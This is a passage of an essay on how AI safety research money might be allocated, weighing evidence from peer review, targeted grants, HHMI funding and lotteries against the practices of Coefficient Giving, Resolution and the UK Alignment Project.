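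Polanyi's alternative to prices requires researchers to see one another's results and roughly agree on what good work looks like. AI companies keep some of their safety research secret, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Tailwind applicants warns that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions. Polanyi was also writing about science in general, where it matters little which problems get solved first, whereas AI safety researchers need particular answers before a deadline.

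Where there are no prices, Hayek's argument is still a good reason to doubt a planner's knowledge, but it does not show that researchers would do better without a planner. Whether they would depends on how badly planners do in practice, and most of the evidence on that comes from other sciences.

### Reviewers disagree

A planner can ask experts for advice, but experts often disagree about which proposals are good. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already accepted or rejected and sent them to new reviewers. The new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with about half if the decisions had been made by tossing a coin.

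Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 cancer research applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the sample contained no really weak applications, and reviewers find it easier to tell good applications from bad ones than to rank the good ones.

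Reviewers' scores contain some information. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed only the grants with scores in the best fifth and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly. Neither team could tell how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Reviewers therefore seem fairly good at removing weak proposals but poor at choosing among strong ones, which is where a funder with many good applicants most needs help.

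Reviewing AI safety proposals is probably harder than reviewing biology proposals. A biologist's grant produces papers that others can count, but Coefficient Giving says a founder in AI safety pursues "an outcome that's nearly impossible to measure". Reviewers also have little time, and thezvi had to rely heavily on heuristics when evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

If a theorist and a policy expert score the same proposal differently, each may have noticed something the other missed. A funder loses that information if it only averages their scores, but may recover it by reading their reasons.

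### Researchers are hard to redirect

Even a planner who knew the ideal portfolio would have to persuade researchers to carry it out. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how much money this takes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists choose their topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers measured how close these topics were to scientists' previous work and looked at who applied. He found that, on average, a scientist needs substantial extra funding to make even a small change of topic.

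Suppose theory is short of people, so a funder has to attract researchers from other subjects and pay three times as much for each one as in interpretability or policy. With square-root returns, theory's best share of the budget falls from 66% in the earlier example to 39%, because each dollar now buys a third as much theory research. Interpretability then gets the largest share, 42%. With logarithmic returns, theory's best share stays at 50%, but the money hires only a third as many people. A planner who budgets in dollars without considering the cost of moving researchers can therefore get much less theory research than intended.

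Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, and he concluded that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

The scientists Myers studied had laboratories, equipment and staff suited to particular problems. A young AI safety researcher with a laptop and rented computing power can change topic more cheaply. But retraining a biologist as an alignment theorist is a much larger change than the small ones Myers studied, and it takes time as well as money. If advanced AI arrives in three years, a researcher who spends two of them retraining has only one left to contribute. An allocator who expects advanced AI soon may do better to choose among people who already work on a topic or something close to it.

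### Control and risky work

Funders who want to know their money is well spent often ask for a detailed plan and regular results, which gives researchers a reason to propose work they are sure they can finish.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, selects people instead of projects. It funds them for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tends to be forgiving at the first review. The usual NIH grant is shorter, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew without results.

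The three economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who had not been appointed, giving more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled the Hughes investigators'. The comparison implied that the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointments, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that got fewer citations than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

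But the Howard Hughes investigators also received generous funding, and the institute may have noticed promise that didn't show in their publication records. The study therefore can't establish how much of the difference came from freedom and patience. It also covers only scientists with proven talent, and the same freedom might help untested researchers less.

Funders have less room to be patient in AI safety, because one with a two-year timeline can't wait five years for the first review. It can still reduce the penalty for failure, for instance by promising in advance that a well-run project with a negative result will count in favour of the next application. Freedom to change direction is also riskier than in most of biology, because a safety researcher may drift into work that mainly makes AI models more capable.

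### One large funder's mistakes

When one organisation provides more than half of the philanthropic money, its errors affect the whole field. Suppose two agendas deserve equal funding and returns are logarithmic, but each funder gives 80% to one agenda and 20% to the other, and is equally likely to favour either. The table shows how much of the money funders waste on average, compared with a 50/50 split.

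| Who gives the money | Average waste, % |
|---|---|
| One funder with the whole budget | 20 |
| One funder with 54%, four smaller ones with 11.5% each, all independent | 7 |
| Five equal funders, all independent | 4 |
| Any number of funders who copy the same one | 20 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of expected giving in 2026, according to Manifund's figures. By these numbers, other funders imitating it would do more harm than the size of its share does. If the smaller funders recognised that it had made a mistake, their 46% of the money would be enough to restore an even split. But they may trust its judgement more than their own, or rely on the same advisers.

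Coefficient Giving also has many grantmakers, who can disagree with one another. It reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This discretion makes the organisation's mistakes less uniform but also removes some chances to catch them. Several of its teams work on particular themes and make grants suited to a range of AI timelines, while another plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years.

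A dominant funder also influences what people propose. Coefficient Giving is proud of having encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, with larger budgets for computing power and salaries. That helps if a grantee has been too cautious, but one that depends on a single funder may find it hard to reply that a small team works better. Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see and, in its FAQ, invites applicants to pitch better ideas, but an applicant who needs the money may still think it safer to choose from the list.

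Evidence about leading scientists suggests that people can defer in this way without being forced to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in these fields, but outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Few of the eminent scientists had formal control over grants or journals when they died, so most outsiders had probably stayed away by choice. A funder might have a stronger effect because it controls money directly, but it can also pay people to disagree with it, which famous scientists seldom do.

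People who could criticise Coefficient's choices often depend on its funding too. Transformer disclosed in its 2025 article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Coefficient was its main funder. Such dependence leaves the field with fewer independent observers who might notice a mistake, though it doesn't show that Transformer's coverage was biased.

Large funders are also likely to miss small projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the established funders suit large grants, repeat grantees and people they already know, which leaves out many independent researchers and early projects. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or requires $30,000 to survive the next quarter. The piece promotes a database meant to fix this, but its account is plausible when staff time is scarce, since a $30,000 grant can take nearly as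 long to check as a much larger one.

Governments have also begun to commit large sums. Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI systems. If more governments fund such work, Coefficient's share of philanthropy will become a less useful measure of its influence over the field.

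### Asking researchers what they would pay

A planner without market prices could try to get similar information by asking people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) did this with American professors in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*. They start from a simple case. If one more unit of material lets a firm make α more goods that sell for p each, the firm should pay up to p × α for that unit. Someone who knows p and the most the firm would pay can therefore calculate its productivity, α, without counting any goods.

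Professors trade salary against research support when they choose between jobs, and the survey presented them with hypothetical trades of this kind. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding, and $68 of salary to avoid an hour of administration.

Bertolotti and colleagues put these answers into a model where a professor's output is α × B^γ × R^(1−γ). Here α is the professor's productivity, B is research funding, R is research time and γ measures how much the person's work depends on money. Professors can also spend time raising funds, so giving them money frees time for research. After accounting for field and other characteristics, professors at the 90th percentile believed they were about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th.

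The researchers calculated what a planner who knew every α and γ could achieve by moving money and administrative duties between professors in the same broad field. Total output rose by about 160% without any extra spending. Matching that gain under the current allocation would require total research budgets to grow by about 41%, or roughly $14 billion a year for all the professors the survey was meant to represent. Moving money alone raised output by about 150%, while moving duties alone raised it by only 1%. The best plan narrowed the spread of budgets by about 18% rather than giving everything to a few stars.

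Bertolotti and colleagues regard these gains as plausible upper bounds. They emailed survey invitations to 131,672 professors, of whom only 3.33% completed the survey, and used the answers of 4,003. Respondents had similar grant and publication records to nonrespondents, which is reassuring. But respondents described hypothetical choices, and their answers reflect how productive they believe they are, so overconfident professors appear more productive than they really are.

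The planner can't get this information from CVs. More productive professors already tended to have more money, but the average gap between professors' actual and ideal budgets was still about $70,000 a year. Job, age, gender and other visible characteristics explained little of the misallocation. Women had roughly $10,000 a year less than the model recommended, and people with strong records of grants and publications had somewhat more.

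So a planner would have to ask, and people would have a reason to exaggerate once grants depended on their answers. Bertolotti and colleagues point to a solution that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a researcher would give up at most $10,000 of salary for a $100,000 grant. She states a maximum price, and the funder draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her maximum, she pays it and gets the grant; otherwise, she pays nothing and gets no grant.

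Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 to a researcher. If she states her maximum as $15,000 and the price is $14,000, she has to pay $4,000 more than the grant is worth to her. If she states $5,000 and the price is $6,000, she misses a bargain. Stating the true $10,000 is always at least as good as stating any other amount. Nobody has yet worked out how to run this in practice when researchers might have to give up tens of thousands of dollars, and a young researcher with no savings may be unable to bid what a grant is worth to them.

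Even honest bids would help an AI safety funder more in choosing whom to support within an agenda than in dividing money between agendas, because a theorist who wrongly believed in a hopeless approach would bid high. The study also assumes that the social value of research is the same multiple of its value to the researcher for everyone. That is doubtful when one topic produces many papers and another produces few but might prevent a disaster. The large gain from reallocation therefore depends on knowledge a planner doesn't yet have, as Hayek would have expected.

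### Three methods now in use

AI safety funders have tried several ways to combine central funding with other people's knowledge. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, for example, relies on the judgement of one organisation's leaders. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is its only funder so far.

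The conditions on the $52 million protect Coefficient from paying for staff and computing power that Resolution can't use. As Resolution describes them, they don't depend on whether the research succeeds, which leaves Resolution free to pursue risky ideas. It says its results might include evidence that alignment is hard. But Coefficient will need another way to judge the research before giving more.

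The grant leaves much of the allocation to Resolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that the organisation was approaching 30 staff and looking for a chief operating officer who would work on, among other questions, how to divide its capital among research bets. Its leaders work with the researchers every day, so they should know more than an outside grantmaker about which bets are going well, but they may also be reluctant to close a colleague's project. The base grant includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend partly on good alignment research elsewhere.

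Under Project Tailwind, founders propose the ideas. Besides two smaller stages, it offers established organisations and exceptional founding teams from $20 million to more than $200 million. Founders can apply for the next stage as soon as they have something to show, even three months after their first grant. Coefficient also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals, which gives outsiders a reason to tell it about founders it doesn't know.

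Coefficient Giving says it may not answer every applicant, and that it automatically filters out proposals its systems identify as AI-generated or that don't directly address catastrophic risks. This saves staff time, but a filter can remove an unusual idea that a person would have recognised. For some ideas, Coefficient would rather fund a new team at an existing organisation, which avoids duplicating offices and management.

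The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, invites researchers everywhere to propose their own projects. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects include one by economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and one by Stanford researchers who want to make the training of AI models more predictable. A planner starting from a list of known alignment researchers might never have contacted either group.

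The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a process in which reviewers first judge short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, and a panel that doesn't include the sponsor assesses the result. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, which makes it less likely that the funders will all reject a good project for the same reason.

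| | Resolution | Project Tailwind | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the work | Resolution's leaders | Founders, with a list of suggestions | Researchers, within a published scope |
| Size of a grant | $160 million | $200,000 to over $200 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| How the funder decides | Direct talks | Written proposal, then a short pitch meeting | Two rounds of review |
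| What later money depends on | Hiring and computing needs | A new application at any time | Reports on milestones, with monthly payment in arrears |

The open call gathers ideas from the most people but is the hardest to expand. Its 60 grants average about £450,000, or roughly $600,000 at 2025 exchange rates. Spending $160 million on grants of that size would mean choosing about 265 projects and, at the same acceptance rate, reading about 3,500 applications. The world has perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers, so this work would take a large share of the field's attention. A single grant to Resolution takes much less work to administer, but it makes all $160 million depend on one decision.

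Payment in arrears protects public money, but a small team may be unable to pay salaries while it waits, and fixed milestones make it awkward to abandon a plan that has stopped making sense. The institute allows payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

The coalition also includes AI companies, which might favour research that helps them sell models if they apply their own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all members, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Governments and foundations are members too, which limits this risk because no company controls all the money.

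Researchers also can't rely on the programme continuing. When UK AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised that the next round would open in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who spent the spring preparing an alignment proposal would have had to find another funder.

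### Lotteries and grants to people

If reviewers can't rank strong proposals, a funder could choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots for the rest. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 applications to an Australian health research funder and simulated how funding decisions would have changed if the scores had varied as much as its reviewers disagreed. About 9% of the applications were always funded, 61% were never funded and 29% were sometimes funded. A lottery would best suit the last group, because their success already depended on chance.

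The Alignment Project's 800 applications can illustrate how much a lottery might lower the quality of funded projects. Suppose the applications' true quality follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 with reviewers' scores. Funding the 60 best-scoring applications would yield projects averaging 0.57 standard deviations above the mean application. Drawing 60 at random from the top 101 would yield an average of 0.49. With a correlation of 0.8, the averages would be 1.51 and 1.31, so a lottery lowers quality more when reviewers' scores are more accurate.

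A lottery after the first stage would have spared the panel from assessing 101 full proposals and given applicants less reason to polish them. In *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions* (2019), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom show that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the time scientists spend writing proposals can cancel out much of the value of the research. But the Alignment Project's applicants used those four weeks to improve their plans with an expert. A lottery that skipped this step might have funded weaker versions of the same projects, though the institute could still have helped the winners after the draw.

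Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. In a survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63% of the applicants who responded accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted it for other kinds of grants. A lottery can therefore work administratively, and many researchers tolerate it, but this isn't evidence that it leads to better research.

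A lottery suits grants of £50,000 much better than grants of $160 million. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across 60 small grants, while the outcome of a single large grant depends on one draw. A lottery is also unsuitable when a bad project could do harm, as a political campaign might, unless reviewers can reliably remove the dangerous projects first.

Funding people instead of projects leaves researchers free to change a plan that they may learn in the second month won't work. Results from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute support giving proven scientists this freedom. In AI safety, a funder could offer an experienced researcher two years of salary and computing power, with a review after the first year, and judge both how well they chose their problems and whether they solved them.

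But choosing people also has problems. Bertolotti and colleagues found that visible characteristics poorly predict who has too few resources, and that people with impressive records already tend to have slightly too many. A funder that looks only for famous names or friends of its grantmakers would make this imbalance worse. It could instead fund many people for six months, using a lottery when it can't rank applicants, and give longer grants to those who do well. This works when six months is enough to produce something a reviewer can judge, which is more likely in experimental interpretability than in alignment theory.
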